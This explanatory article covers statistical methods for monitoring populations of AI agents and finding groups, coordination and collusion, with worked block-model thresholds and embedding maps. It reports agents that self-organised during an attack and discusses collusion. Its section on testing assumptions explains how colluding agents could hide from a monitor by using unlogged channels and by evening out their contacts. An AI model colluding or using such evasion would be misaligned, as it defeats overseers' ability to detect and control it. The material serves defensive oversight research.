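# Monitoring populations of interacting AI agents: what observations reveal about groups and coordination

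## Agents, records and the groups to be found

Monitoring a population of AI agents means observing many AI systems at once to learn how they affect one another. An agent is a running AI system, usually built on a language model, that takes actions over many steps, such as reading pages, writing files, sending messages and making payments. A population is all the agents that can affect one another in the setting under study, such as a marketplace, a discussion site or one company's servers. Whoever oversees a population will often want to know which agents form groups and whether the members of a group are coordinating. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Oversight and Control* describes collusion and cascading failures as phenomena of the whole population, which methods designed for individual agents may miss. Agents have also begun to coordinate outside the laboratory without being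 asked. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, hundreds of OpenAI agents organised themselves into teams during a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The two main kinds of evidence are records of who interacted with whom and measurements of each individual agent, and they can point to different groups. The table illustrates this with an invented population of six agents. Its counts are messages exchanged in one day, and its last two columns come from examining each agent separately.

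| Agent | A | B | C | D | E | F | Model | Would report another agent's mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 14 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | X | yes |
| B | 14 | – | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Y | no |
| C | 9 | 11 | – | 1 | 0 | 0 | X | yes |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | – | 12 | 8 | Y | no |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 | – | 10 | X | yes |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 10 | – | Y | no |

The counts summarise an interaction log, a record of events between agents with times and participants. The events here are messages, but they could also be replies, edits to a shared page or payments. An interaction graph shows each agent in the log as a dot and joins each pair that exchanged something with a line. In this case the graph has two triangles, A–B–C and D–E–F, with a single message between them. A community detection algorithm, which divides a graph into groups with dense connections inside and sparse ones between, would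 return the two triangles as groups.

The model and the test answer are per-agent attributes, meaning that an overseer can measure them on one agent alone. Other examples are an agent's activity rate and its activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. The model and the test answer put A, C and E in one set and B, D and F in the other. Group structure is a division of agents into sets, where agents in the same set are more alike in how they interact, how they behave or what goals they pursue than agents in different sets. The six agents have two such divisions.

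*The ground truth about metadata and community detection in networks* (Peel, Larremore and Clauset, 2016) argues against treating attributes as the correct answer when looking for groups in a graph. When the graph and attributes disagree, the algorithm may have done badly, but there are three other possibilities: the attribute is unrelated to who interacts, the two capture different aspects of the population, or the graph contains no groups. One of the paper's examples is a karate club of 34 members that split in a dispute. Dividing the club's social graph by faction fits the links well, but under one common statistical model, dividing it into leaders and followers fits them better. One member had more ties to the president's side but joined the instructor's for a reason the graph doesn't record. He was two weeks from his black-belt exam and would otherwise have had to start again as a novice.

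Peel and colleagues also prove that any given graph could have come from several different processes, each with its own true groups, so no method can recover the true groups from links without assumptions about how the links arose. Hric, Darst and Fortunato (2014), in *Community detection in networks*, compared groups found from links with groups defined by attributes across a collection of real datasets and got a poor match with every method they tried.

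Coordination is dependence between agents' actions that comes from their influence on one another or from a shared plan, beyond what common inputs explain. Neither division of the six agents is enough to establish it. Suppose all six bid in an auction. A, B and C are coordinating if they stop outbidding one another after their messages and would have kept bidding without them. Collusion is coordination by some agents towards an end that the system's designers or the other parties did not intend. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) places it in competitive settings, such as markets, where people do not want the agents to cooperate. If the auction rules allow a buyer to enter three agents as a team, the same conduct is ordinary teamwork, but the table would look the same.

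Judgements about human groups differ in the same way. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2024) describes how teenagers organised on TikTok in June 2020 to reserve seats at a Donald Trump rally and leave them empty. Facebook's head of security said his company would not have acted, because the campaign used no fake accounts and did not aim to mislead Facebook's users.

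### Four things that look alike

Agents may act alike because they are talking to each other or pursuing a shared plan. They may also act alike because they are similar, for instance copies of one model, or because they are reacting to the same outside event, such as a price change or a server failure. Several of these explanations can be true at once.

*Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) illustrates the difficulty of explaining why friends act alike with a parent's question about whether you would jump off a bridge if your friend Joey did. Ian might jump because Joey inspired him, because they became friends through a shared taste for thrills, or because the bridge they were both standing on was breaking apart. The explanation matters in practice because restraining Joey tends to keep Ian from jumping only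 if there is influence between them.

Their proof that records alone cannot generally separate influence from similarity supposes that an unrecorded trait affects both whom people befriend and how they act. If Ian and Joey are friends, their traits are probably similar. Joey's conduct yesterday therefore gives information about Ian's trait, which helps determine what Ian does today. So Joey's past conduct predicts Ian's present conduct even if Joey has no effect on Ian. More records of the same sort do not help. The analyst must observe the trait, or at least the part of it that drives either the friendships or the conduct, or make strong assumptions. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) adds that people who share ties also tend to share surroundings, and that data rich enough to control for every relevant similarity are expensive and seldom exist. Among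 AI agents, the unrecorded trait could be the same underlying model or the same instructions.

Where overseers control the system, they can block a channel, run a copy of an agent alone or change what an agent sees. Researchers who study friendship mostly can't intervene in these ways.

| Two explanations | An observation that could separate them |
|---|---|
| Talking, or similar | Block the channel. Copies of one model go on acting alike without it; an effect of the messages should fade. |
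| Talking, or reacting to one event | Compare times. An event moves agents that have no contact with each other at about the same moment, while influence reaches an agent only after a message does. |
| Talking, or following a shared plan | Check later actions against the messages. Agents can chat with no effect on what they do, and can follow a plan they received before the log began. |
| Similar, or reacting to one event | Show the event to agents on other models and withhold it from some of the copies. |
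| Similar, or following a shared plan | Run one copy alone on the same task. If it no longer leaves half the work undone, it had been relying on a partner. |
| Reacting to one event, or following a shared plan | Look for actions that precede the event, or that fit together. A common cause tends to produce the same action many times over; a plan can divide the work. |

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had agents propose whole numbers whose sum had to match a hidden target. The agents did not know how many others there were, and they exchanged no messages, so a message log would have been empty. After each round they all received the same feedback, "too high" or "too low", which made their guesses swing together whether or not they coordinated. Riedl compared the real sequences of guesses with two kinds of scrambled ones. In one, he broke the link between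 each agent's identity and its guesses. In the other, he shifted agents' sequences in time, which preserves each agent's own dynamics but destroys the alignment between agents. Agents with plain instructions showed strong patterns over time but little alignment with one another. When he gave each agent a persona and told it to think about what the others might do, the agents settled into stable, complementary roles.

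A shared plan is the hardest of the four to establish. Mannocci and colleagues note that an observer usually has to infer the actors' intent from their visible actions, and a viral trend can align many people's actions without an organiser.

### What counts as one agent

The table assumes six agents, but a real log may list only account names, and an account name, a running instance, a model and an operator are different units. *AI Identity* (2026) distinguishes the model, the agent and the execution. The model is the trained artifact. The agent is built on the model, and its instructions, credentials and tools can change while the model stays the same. An execution is a particular instance of the agent running on some machine, and one agent configuration may run as thousands of executions at once. The operator is the person or firm on whose behalf the agent runs.

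If A and C are two accounts of a single running instance, nine of the messages are from an agent to itself, and the first triangle is only a pair. The population then has six accounts, five instances and two models. If it also has only one operator, the two triangles may just be two departments of a company.

The law also has to decide what counts as one agent. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a household assistant that spawns seventeen copies of itself to speed up an internet connection, consults other companies' agents, and ends up using a defence contractor's network without permission. They ask whether the assistant and its copies are one agent or eighteen. They distinguish "thin" identity, which ties each action to a responsible human, from "thick" identity, which sorts AI systems into persistent units with coherent goals of their own. Thin identity requires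 good records. Thick identity is hard for a monitor to assume, because it is often trying to find out which instances share goals. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes proposals for identifiers that would distinguish individual instances, even separate conversations with the same model, but says it is too early to tell whether they will work at scale.

### Comparing a pattern with chance

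A null model describes how the data would look without coordination. The simplest way to apply one is a permutation test, which shuffles labels many times. The p-value is the fraction of shuffles that give a result at least as extreme as the observed one.

In the six-agent table, 17 of the 65 messages pass between agents on the same model. We can test whether this number is unusual by keeping the messages fixed and reassigning the model labels. Six agents can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways. These splits average 26 same-model messages, and the real split has the fewest. The log therefore shows no sign that agents prefer to message others on the same model, and gives a faint hint of the opposite. With so few agents, this test could not have given a p-value below one in ten, even if the labels had matched the two triangles exactly and 64 messages had stayed within a model.

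Peel and colleagues ran a test of this type on lawyers in one firm, with separate graphs for friendship, shared work and advice. The lawyers' law school was not significantly related to any of the three graphs (p-values from 0.13 to 0.92), while other attributes had p-values below one in a million.

The result of a shuffle test depends on what the shuffle holds fixed. In *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026) score pairs of social media accounts by how similar their shared posts, hashtags and links are, giving more weight to rare items. Busy accounts overlap by chance, so the null model reassigns items among accounts while preserving, at least approximately, how active each account is and how popular each item is. In data from a Cuban influence campaign, two pairs of accounts both had a hashtag similarity near 0.74, so a fixed similarity threshold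 would have treated them the same. The p-value was below 0.01 for the less active pair but above 0.9 for the more active pair, whose accounts would usually have overlapped even more by chance alone.

A small p-value rules out only the explanations included in the null model. Silva and colleagues' null model accounts for activity and popularity, but two strangers who share an enthusiasm and follow the same news could still overlap more than it predicts. Mannocci and colleagues regard the lack of well-defined null models as a basic gap in the study of online coordination.

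A statistical test for coordination can also go wrong in ways that are easy to overlook. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (Murtuza, 2026) analysed the edit log of a small German wiki that agents had adopted as a message board, to test whether edits close together in time on one page came from different agents more often than chance predicts. The first run compared the log with shuffled data and gave a p-value of about 0.0005, which looked like strong evidence of coordination. But the program had already discarded every pair of edits by the same agent, so all 2,286,667 remaining pairs were between different agents before the shuffling, and no shuffle could have produced as many. Murtuza noticed the error only because two totals were identical.

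When pairs were chosen without regard to authorship, 88.55% of 27,162 pairs joined different agents, significantly fewer than expected by chance. Agents were mostly making several edits in a row. A test only for an excess of cross-agent pairs would not have detected this, so Murtuza recommends testing in both directions and stating which one the result supports. He also excluded a few pages that nearly every visitor edits. Restoring eight of them raised the number of pairs to 556,513, and the added pairs far outnumbered the rest.

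### False alarms when collusion is rare

Most detectors give each case a score, and researchers commonly summarise their quality with the AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random true case above a random innocent one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. If two colluding groups score 0.9 and 0.4 and three innocent groups score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the colluding group scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. The best method of Silva and colleagues averaged about 0.75 over nine influence campaigns. Its ranking was almost perfect for a Venezuelan campaign, but its AUROC was only about a third for one of the Iranian campaigns, where it tended to rank ordinary accounts as more suspicious than the real operatives.

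The AUROC takes no account of how rare the true cases are. Suppose that 1 group in 1,000 colludes, and that a monitor catches 90% of colluding groups and raises a false alarm on 1% of innocent ones. Among 100,000 groups, 100 collude and the monitor flags 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 innocent groups. Only 90 of its 1,089 alarms are right, about 8%. In general:

share of alarms that are right = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)

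Raising the detection rate to 100% increases the share to only about 9%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% increases it to 47%. Running a second monitor with the same error rates on the flagged groups would increase it to 89% if its mistakes were independent of the first monitor's. They may well not be, because one busy hour can make many uncoordinated groups look coordinated on several measures at once.

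In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) worked through the same problem for computer break-ins. He assumed a small installation with a million log entries a day and two intrusions, each touching ten entries. Even if a detector caught every intrusion, it would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 harmless entries for two thirds of its alarms to be right. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms would be right, and he expected the person on duty to stop paying attention well before the rate got that high.

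The choice of unit also affects the number of false alarms. A thousand innocent agents form 499,500 pairs, so testing every pair at a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 5,000 false alarms, while testing every agent at the same rate would produce about ten.

An overseer therefore needs to know what any observation of a population requires and how it could mislead. Observations can require money, computing time and access to the agents or their records, and some overseers have more access than others. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) finds that existing logs cover each agent's local activity in detail but capture interactions between agents less consistently, so the logs an overseer already has are often poorly suited to finding groups. Counting messages is easy where a log exists, but the count can make two teams doing ordinary work look as if they are conspiring. Rerunning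 the agents with the message channel blocked would reveal more, but only someone who controls the agents can do it.

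## Recovering hidden groups in a worked two-group model

An analyst who invents a population and chooses its groups can calculate how much of the interaction log an overseer would need to recover those groups. The standard tool for this is the stochastic block model, which generates random graphs with hidden groups. In its simplest version, a fair coin toss assigns each of n agents to one of two groups. Each pair of agents then gets a link with probability a/n if the two share a group and b/n if they do not. The overseer sees the links but not the group assignments.

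An agent has on average a/2 contacts in its own group, not a, because the group has about n/2 members and the agent links to each with probability a/n. Likewise, it has on average b/2 contacts in the other group. The parameter a is the average number of contacts an agent would have if the whole population belonged to its group. The mean degree, or average number of contacts per agent, is (a + b)/2.

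Because the probabilities shrink as n grows, the average number of contacts per agent stays the same in a larger population. Large real networks tend to be sparse in this way. *Reconstruction and Estimation in the Planted Partition Model* (Mossel, Neeman and Sly, 2012) cites a LinkedIn dataset with about seven million members and 30 million links, an average of fewer than nine contacts per member.

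### The detection threshold

In a large sparse population, an overseer can recover the groups better than chance if

(a − b)² > 2(a + b)

and cannot otherwise. "Better than chance" means that the share of agents in the right group stays above one half by some fixed margin, however large the population gets. Dividing the left side by the right gives a signal ratio, which has to exceed 1. Here are two populations with the same mean degree:

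| | 7–3 log | 6–4 log |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | 14 and 6 | 12 and 8 |
| Average contacts inside and across | 7 and 3 | 6 and 4 |
| Mean degree | 10 | 10 |
| (a − b)² | 64 | 16 |
| 2(a + b) | 40 | 40 |
| Signal ratio | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Better-than-chance recovery | possible | impossible from the log alone |

The threshold can be explained by following links outwards from one agent to its contacts, their contacts and so on. *Detectability thresholds and optimal algorithms for community structure in dynamic networks* (Ghasemian, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) treats each link as passing on the group label with probability (a − b)/(a + b) and otherwise passing on a random one. That probability is 0.4 in the 7–3 log and 0.2 in the 6–4 log. Each step outwards reaches ten times as many agents, but their groups are more weakly correlated with the starting agent's. Each weak clue adds evidence in proportion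 to the square of its correlation, so each step multiplies the total evidence by 10 × 0.4² = 1.6 in the 7–3 log and by 10 × 0.2² = 0.4 in the 6–4 log. Distant agents therefore still carry information about the starting agent's group in the 7–3 log, but that information dies out in the 6–4 log.

Physicists predicted this threshold with non-rigorous methods before mathematicians proved it. Mossel, Neeman and Sly's 2012 paper proves that at or below the threshold, even someone who has the whole graph and knows one agent's group can only guess whether another randomly chosen agent belongs to it. Below the threshold, there is also no reliable way to distinguish the graph from one with no groups at all. The groups in the 6–4 log therefore can't be recovered from it, even though agents have three contacts inside their group for every two outside.

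Longer loops give stronger evidence of groups in the 7–3 log. In a large population with mean degree 10 and no groups, the expected number of triangles is about 167. The 7–3 log should have about 177, but chance moves the count by about 13 either way, so counting triangles cannot reliably reveal the groups. For loops of ten agents, the 7–3 log's expected excess over a population with no groups is about 52,000, more than twice the chance variation of about 22,000. In the 6–4 log, the expected excess is only about 51, far less than the chance variation.

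Mossel, Neeman and Sly proved the positive half of the conjecture in *A Proof Of The Block Model Threshold Conjecture* (2013), and Laurent Massoulié proved it independently. The 2013 paper's algorithm compares the number of paths between agents with the number expected by chance, and its running time grows only slightly faster than the population. But Mossel, Neeman and Sly never implemented it, and the constants in the proof are very large.

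Recovery that is better than chance may still be far from accurate. *Exact Recovery in the Data Block Model* (2026) notes that error-free recovery is impossible when the mean degree stays constant. One reason is that some agents, about 1 in 22,000 at mean degree 10, have no contacts from which to infer their group. In *Harnessing Multiple Correlated Networks for Exact Community Recovery*, Rácz and Zhang (2024) give a condition for error-free recovery that is equivalent to (√a − √b)²/2 > ln n. For 100,000 agents who divide their contacts 7 to 3, this requires a mean degree above about 138.

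*Optimal Community Recovery by Spectrally Initialized Variational EM* (Liu, Wang and Yue, 2026) analyses an algorithm that estimates the link probabilities and group sizes from the same graph it divides. The leading term of the paper's error formula suggests that the algorithm would misplace about 24 of the 100,000 agents at a mean degree of 100. This is only a rough guide, because the result holds in the limit of growing mean degree. An overseer could use a much less accurate division to choose where to look first than to decide which agents to suspend.

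### Losing part of the log

An overseer may have only part of a log because of storage limits, privacy rules or missing access. Rácz and Zhang use the fact that keeping each link independently with probability s produces another block model, with parameters sa and sb. The new signal ratio is

(sa − sb)² ÷ 2(sa + sb) = s × the original ratio.

The 7–3 log reaches the threshold when s = 1/1.6 = 0.625, so it can lose up to 37.5% of its links at random before recovery becomes impossible.

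The ratio also depends on what the overseer samples. Following a random 62.5% of the agents, and recording only the links among them, reduces the ratio by the same factor even though it keeps just 39% of the links. Sampling messages can reduce the ratio less, because a pair stays linked as long as one of its messages is kept. If a log keeps one message in ten, a pair that exchanged 14 messages has a 77% chance of staying linked, compared with 10% for a pair that exchanged one.

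Companies can also recover groups by combining partial logs that are too sparse on their own. Suppose two companies each hold an independent random half of the 7–3 log. Each half has a ratio of 0.8, which is too low to recover the groups. Together the halves contain 75% of the links, and the ratio is 1.2, which is high enough.

This assumes that both companies use the same name for the same agent. If they use different pseudonyms, an analyst has to match the accounts by their patterns of links. Matching all of them correctly requires s² times the mean degree to exceed ln n. For two half-logs of 100,000 agents, that means about 46 contacts per agent. Rácz and Zhang prove that an analyst can sometimes recover every agent's group from several logs without being able to match every account, but their result also assumes that the number of contacts per agent grows with n.

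### Adding measurements of each agent

The contextual stochastic block model adds per-agent attributes to the graph. Deshpande, Montanari and colleagues (2018), in *Contextual Stochastic Block Models*, suppose that each agent has p measurements, which could be its answers to p test questions. Each answer is random noise plus a slight tilt that depends on the agent's group. The questions differ in how much they tilt and in which direction, and the overseer does not know these weights. With noise of standard deviation 1, agent i's answer to question j is

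√(μ/n) × (+1 or −1, by group) × (weight of question j) + noise.

Better-than-chance recovery is possible when

λ² + μ²/γ > 1.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| n | number of agents | 10,000 |
| p | measurements per agent | 1,000 |
| γ | n/p, the number of agents for each measurement | 10 |
| μ | strength of the link between attributes and groups | 2.65 |
| μ²/γ | signal ratio of the attributes | 0.7 |
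| λ | (a − b) ÷ √(2(a + b)) | 0.63 |
| λ² | signal ratio of the log | 0.4 |

The 6–4 log in this example is not enough to recover the groups by itself, because 0.4 is below the threshold of 1. The attributes are also not enough by themselves, at 0.7, and the two groups' average answers to a typical question differ by only about 3% of the standard deviation of the noise. Together the two sources reach 1.1, so an overseer with both can recover the groups better than chance.

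The formula gives the right answer when either source is useless. If the attributes are useless, μ is 0 and the condition reduces to the log's own threshold. If the log is useless, it reduces to μ² > γ, which statisticians already knew from random matrix theory. Deshpande and colleagues derived the combined threshold with a physics method and proved it for graphs with a large mean degree. Lu and Sen (2020), in *Contextual Stochastic Block Model*, proved it for every mean degree above 1. Their method counts paths between agents that run partly through links and partly through similar answers, in proportion to the two ratios. In the example, the paths would take four steps through the log for every seven through the attributes.

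Recovering the groups is hard largely because the overseer doesn't know which questions distinguish them. If it knew the weights in the example, it could put about 70% of agents in the right group from their answers alone. Knowing which group a few agents belong to helps less. Deshpande and colleagues cite a proof that, in a sparse graph below its threshold, knowing the groups of a vanishing share of agents does not make recovery possible. They contrast this with attributes, which do shift the threshold.

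*Heterogeneous Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandits on Stochastic Block Models* (Xu, Shan and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to simple learning agents that repeatedly choose between options with uncertain rewards. An agent's cluster determines which other agents it can likely communicate with and what rewards it receives. The algorithm uses the rewards to help find the clusters.

### Recovering groups from activity alone

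An overseer with no log of interactions may still be able to see when each agent is active, for example from its use of computing power. Chevallier and Ost (2024), in *Community Detection for Binary Graphical Models in High Dimension*, prove that this can be enough to recover hidden groups. In their model, each of N units is either active or silent at every time step. An active unit makes the units it influences more likely to be active at the next step if it belongs to one group, and less likely if it belongs to the other. The observer never sees which units influence which.

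One of their methods measures how each unit's activity covaries with every other unit's activity one step later, then adds up the results for each unit. Exciting units have higher totals than inhibiting ones, so the totals separate the groups. The share of misclassified units approaches zero if the number of time steps is much larger than N, the number of units, ignoring logarithmic factors. They prove that this requirement is close to the best possible. Their guarantee of classifying every unit correctly requires many more than N² steps, though they suspect that fewer would be enough. With 1,000 agents and one reading a minute, N steps take 17 hours and N² steps take almost two years.

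These groups differ from those in the block model. Exciting and inhibiting units are equally likely to influence members of either group, so a graph of their links would show no dense clusters. The method separates agents by role, for example those that start work from those that stop it, but does not necessarily identify teams.

Other methods look for ordinary communities in signals from the nodes. *Spectral partitioning of time-varying networks with unobserved edges* (2019) reports that, if the links keep changing while the groups stay fixed, these signals can give a better division than one complete snapshot of the links. *Community detection in networks without observing edges* (2018) advises against measuring how similar every pair of nodes is in activity and then dividing the resulting graph. With many agents, the comparisons require a lot of computation, and the similarities are very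 sensitive to noise.

A server failure can mislead all of these methods. If some agents restart faster than others, the early ones will appear to have set off the late ones.

### How costs grow with the population

For a given mix of contacts inside and across groups, the number of contacts per agent needed to cross the log's threshold does not depend on population size. A log of 100,000 agents with ten contacts each has 500,000 links, and doubling the population at the same contact rate doubles the links. Computing time can grow at nearly the same rate, since the algorithm of Ghasemian and colleagues takes time proportional to the number of links, without examining every pair of agents.

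How much attribute data an overseer needs depends on what the overseer wants to learn from it. If a group's average answer to each question is shifted by a typical amount δ, measured in standard deviations of the noise, the attributes' signal ratio is n × p × δ⁴. For a given δ, the threshold therefore depends only on the total number of answers, n × p. With δ = 0.1, the threshold is 10,000 answers, which 100 agents could provide by answering 100 questions each.

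Assigning a particular agent to its group still depends heavily on that agent's own answers. Even if the overseer knew the weights, it would need about 270 answers from an agent to assign it correctly 95% of the time, or 27 million answers for 100,000 agents. Someone has to run the agents to get those answers, while a platform may produce its log as part of its normal operation.

| Source and aim | What the overseer needs | Effect of doubling the population |
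|---|---|---|
| Log, better than chance | a fixed number of contacts per agent | twice the links |
| Log, no errors | contacts per agent that grow with ln n | slightly more than twice the links |
| Fixed set of test questions | p answers from each agent | twice the answers |
| Similarity of every pair | n(n − 1)/2 comparisons | about four times the comparisons |
| Activity, vanishing share of errors | many more than n readings per agent | about four times the readings |
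| Activity, no errors, by the proven method | many more than n² readings per agent | about eight times the readings |

### Testing the assumptions against AI agents

The block model assumes that links are missing only at random, but agents with a private channel hide particular links. Suppose each agent in the 7–3 population moves one of its seven inside contacts to an unlogged channel. The log then shows six inside contacts and three across for each agent, so a = 12, b = 6 and the signal ratio is 36/36 = 1. The groups are no longer recoverable, although only a tenth of the contacts are missing. Random loss would have to remove 37.5% of the contacts to lower the ratio as far.

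Members who avoid one another completely are easier to find. The threshold depends on the size of the difference between a and b, not its direction, so a population with three contacts inside and seven across has the same ratio of 1.6 as the 7–3 population. With three contacts across, the groups stay hidden if agents have between one and six contacts inside. Agents that wanted to escape detection would therefore do best to contact their own group about as often as they contact the other.

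Even then, the timing of links could reveal the groups. *Random graph models for dynamic networks* (2016) tests an algorithm on simulated networks where links are equally common inside and across groups but appear and disappear at different rates. The algorithm recovers the groups from these rates if it has enough snapshots of the network. This approach could detect agents that make a normal number of contacts but keep the same partners for unusually long.

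Groups of AI agents may also change quickly as operators start new instances or assign new tasks. In Ghasemian and colleagues' model, an agent keeps its group from one time step to the next with probability η, and otherwise draws a new one at random. Given a long series of logs, the signal ratio of each log needs to exceed only

(1 − η²) ÷ (1 + η²).

If each day's log is a 6–4 log with a ratio of 0.4, this requires η to be above about 0.65. If the groups never change, even a very slight preference eventually becomes detectable. Merging three days of 6–4 logs, for example, raises the ratio to 1.2. The calculation assumes that agents draw fresh contacts every day. If the same pairs talk each day, the later logs add little.

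Assuming two equal groups is also generous, since colluding agents may be a small minority. For k equal groups, Ghasemian and colleagues put the threshold where the two parameters differ by k times the square root of the mean degree. At a mean degree of 10, recovering two groups requires agents to have about 6.6 of their ten contacts inside their own group, compared with five by chance. Recovering ten groups requires about 3.8, compared with one by chance. For more than four groups, theorists conjecture that recovery is possible somewhat below this threshold, but only with computing time that grows exponentially.

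Different rules apply to very small teams. *Phase Transition for Stochastic Block Model with more than $\sqrt{n}$ Communities (II)* (2025) treats cases such as a million agents in teams of fewer than a thousand, where the method counts particular small patterns of links. None of these results directly covers one small group hidden in a large unstructured population.

The model also assumes that every agent has a similar number of contacts and that each link is drawn independently. Neither is true of real logs, such as those of the German wiki and Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. If 100 agents edit one page and the analyst links everyone who edited it, that page produces 4,950 links that are not independent. An agent that assigns tasks to hundreds of others is also a problem, because simple algorithms that work well on dense graphs can fail on sparse ones when a few nodes have far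 more links than the rest.

The log and the attributes may also reflect different groups, with contacts depending on an agent's team and test answers on its model. Gong, Huang and Li (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Community Detection in Contextual Multi-Layer Stochastic Block Models*, calculate the threshold when the two divisions agree for only a share (1 + ρ)/2 of agents. If R is the log's signal ratio and neither source is enough alone, recovery requires

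μ²/γ + ρ⁴R ÷ (1 − (1 − ρ⁴)R) > 1.

With the earlier values of 0.7 for the attributes and 0.4 for the log, the total is 1.1 at full agreement and just over 1 at 95% agreement. At 90% it is 0.91, so recovery fails. In the table, the models match the triangles for only four of the six agents. At that level of agreement, the log would add less than 0.01 to the total.

Strong attributes can also mislead the overseer. If agents' answers depend so heavily on which model they run that μ²/γ is above 1 on its own, an algorithm will recover a real division of the population, but it will be by model, and the overseer may mistake the groups for teams. Adding the log's ratio to the attributes' ratio assumes that the two sources are independent given the groups. Copies with the same instructions may both answer alike and seek out the same contacts, in which case the sum counts some evidence twice.

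## Testing and questioning agents one at a time

An overseer who cannot read a model's activations can still measure attributes by asking every agent the same questions. The answers are text, so the overseer has to turn them into numbers before looking for groups or changes. The Data Kernel Perspective Space does this by representing each agent as a point, with agents that answer alike placed close together. *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bridgeford and Helm, 2026) extends the method to follow agents over time.

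### From answers to a map

The method has five steps:

1. Choose a set of questions and put each one to every agent several times, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time.
2. Convert each answer into a list of numbers with an embedding model, a program that gives texts with similar meanings similar lists.
3. Average the lists for each question. Each agent now has a table with one row of numbers per question.
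4. Compute the distance between every pair of agents: subtract one table from the other, square the differences, add them up and take the square root.
5. Place the agents as points in a few dimensions so that the distances between points match the distances between tables as closely as possible. The standard technique for this is multidimensional scaling.

Suppose an overseer asks agents A, B and C two questions and uses an embedding that turns each answer into one number. A's averages for the two questions are 0.9 and 0.2, C's are 0.8 and 0.2, and B's are 0.1 and 0.6. The distance between A and C is 0.1, while B is about 0.9 from A and 0.8 from C, so the map shows A and C together and B apart. Bridgeford and Helm used 100 questions and 768 numbers per answer, so each agent's table held 76,800 numbers, which they reduced to three dimensions.

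The map depends on the questions, so two agents that differ only on subjects the questions don't cover will appear at the same point. Bridgeford and Helm say there is little guidance on how broad a set of questions needs to be. The embedding model mattered much less, as their results were almost the same with four different models.

The overseer follows agents over time by repeating the questions at several dates and treating each agent at each date as a separate item. For example, 99 agents at 14 dates give 1,386 points on one map. Separate maps for each date would be hard to compare because multidimensional scaling fixes only the distances between points, so each map could be rotated or flipped differently.

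### Testing for a change

Bridgeford and Helm tried the method on 99 agents that imitated members of the US Congress. The agents all ran on the same small model, Ministral-8B, and differed only in the politician's name they answered under and a database of that politician's tweets. There were 100 questions on each of three topics: public health, general politics, and candy and chocolate. Each agent answered each question 25 times at each of 14 dates between 2018 and 2024, and a program retrieved the two most relevant tweets posted up to that date. The roughly 10.4 million answers took around 126 hours on one H100, a data-centre graphics processor. Agents that use a larger model or browse the web before answering would need more computing time.

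The test for whether an agent has changed starts with the distance between its points at two dates. Some distance will appear by chance because the agent's answers vary. A permutation test therefore pools the agent's repeated answers from both dates, randomly splits them into two sets, and measures the distance between these sets on the existing map.

In simulations with known changes, this test detected nearly as many as a comparison method that had information about the data's hidden structure. But it raised false alarms on 5–10% of unchanged agents instead of the intended 5%. The Congress study ran 1,287 tests per topic, comparing 99 agents across 13 pairs of consecutive dates. Even if no agent had changed, between 64 and 129 of those tests would have come out positive. Repeating each question more times lowers the false-alarm rate, but Bridgeford and Helm decided against a fourfold increase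 in computation. They also offer a version that uses separate sets of the repeated answers for drawing the map and for testing. Its false-alarm rate is close to 5%, though it misses slightly more real changes.

The test for a change in a group compares all the group's points at one date with all its points at another. Each shuffle swaps the two dates for a random selection of agents, on average half of them. The test needs much less computation because it never has to place new points on the map, and its false-alarm rate stayed near 5%. However, the overseer has to name the group in advance, for instance all agents with the same tools, because the test can't find which group changed.

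The agents' answers about public health, general politics and candy all changed, but the timing differed. The largest changes on public health clustered around the first two years of the COVID-19 pandemic, with a rank correlation of 0.51 between the size of a change and its closeness to the middle of that period (p = 0.014). The correlation was weaker for general politics (0.34, p = 0.11) and absent for candy (0.01, p = 0.96). Without the candy questions, an analyst could not have separated the effect of the pandemic from general drift in how the politicians wrote.

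These agents changed together without exchanging messages because the politicians behind the tweets were reacting to the same event and to one another. The test doesn't identify which part of an agent changed, such as its model, tools or stored documents. It also assumes that each answer is independent of the others, which suits agents that answer isolated questions but not agents that carry a conversation from one question to the next.

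Agents' positions on the map can still contain information about who talks to whom. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) reports that the 2024 study that introduced the map found a correlation between agents' positions and deliberate changes to their communication network. An overseer without a message log might therefore treat closeness on the map as a hint of a hidden channel, but copies of one model would also sit close together without any contact.

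### Monitoring agents that keep changing

Agents that learn from one another change all the time, so a test for any change would flag them constantly. Helm and colleagues instead use control charts, a tool from factory quality control that tracks one number over time and raises an alarm when the number moves too far from its usual range.

To get one number for a whole population, they compare the cloud of agents' points at each time with the clouds at all other times. They then apply a form of multidimensional scaling again, this time to the population's states, to place each time step on a line. The usual range is a reference period's average plus or minus a few standard deviations. With limits at three standard deviations and normally distributed readings, about 1 reading in 370 would cause a false alarm.

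In the experiment, five agents running on GPT-4o-mini answered 50 questions. The correct answers to 40 of them stayed the same, and each of the other ten answers had a 4% chance of changing at every step. Each agent began with a share of the answers and could learn the rest only by asking the others. Agents that stuck to the first answer they learned fell to about 20% accuracy on the changing questions. Agents that favoured recent answers did much better, but their positions on the map never settled.

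A fixed baseline caused repeated false alarms with these better agents. Helm and colleagues set the limits from steps 100 to 300, and the population then drifted below the lower limit, though no agent was misbehaving. An adaptive chart, which recalculates its limits from the latest 200 steps, mostly avoided these alarms.

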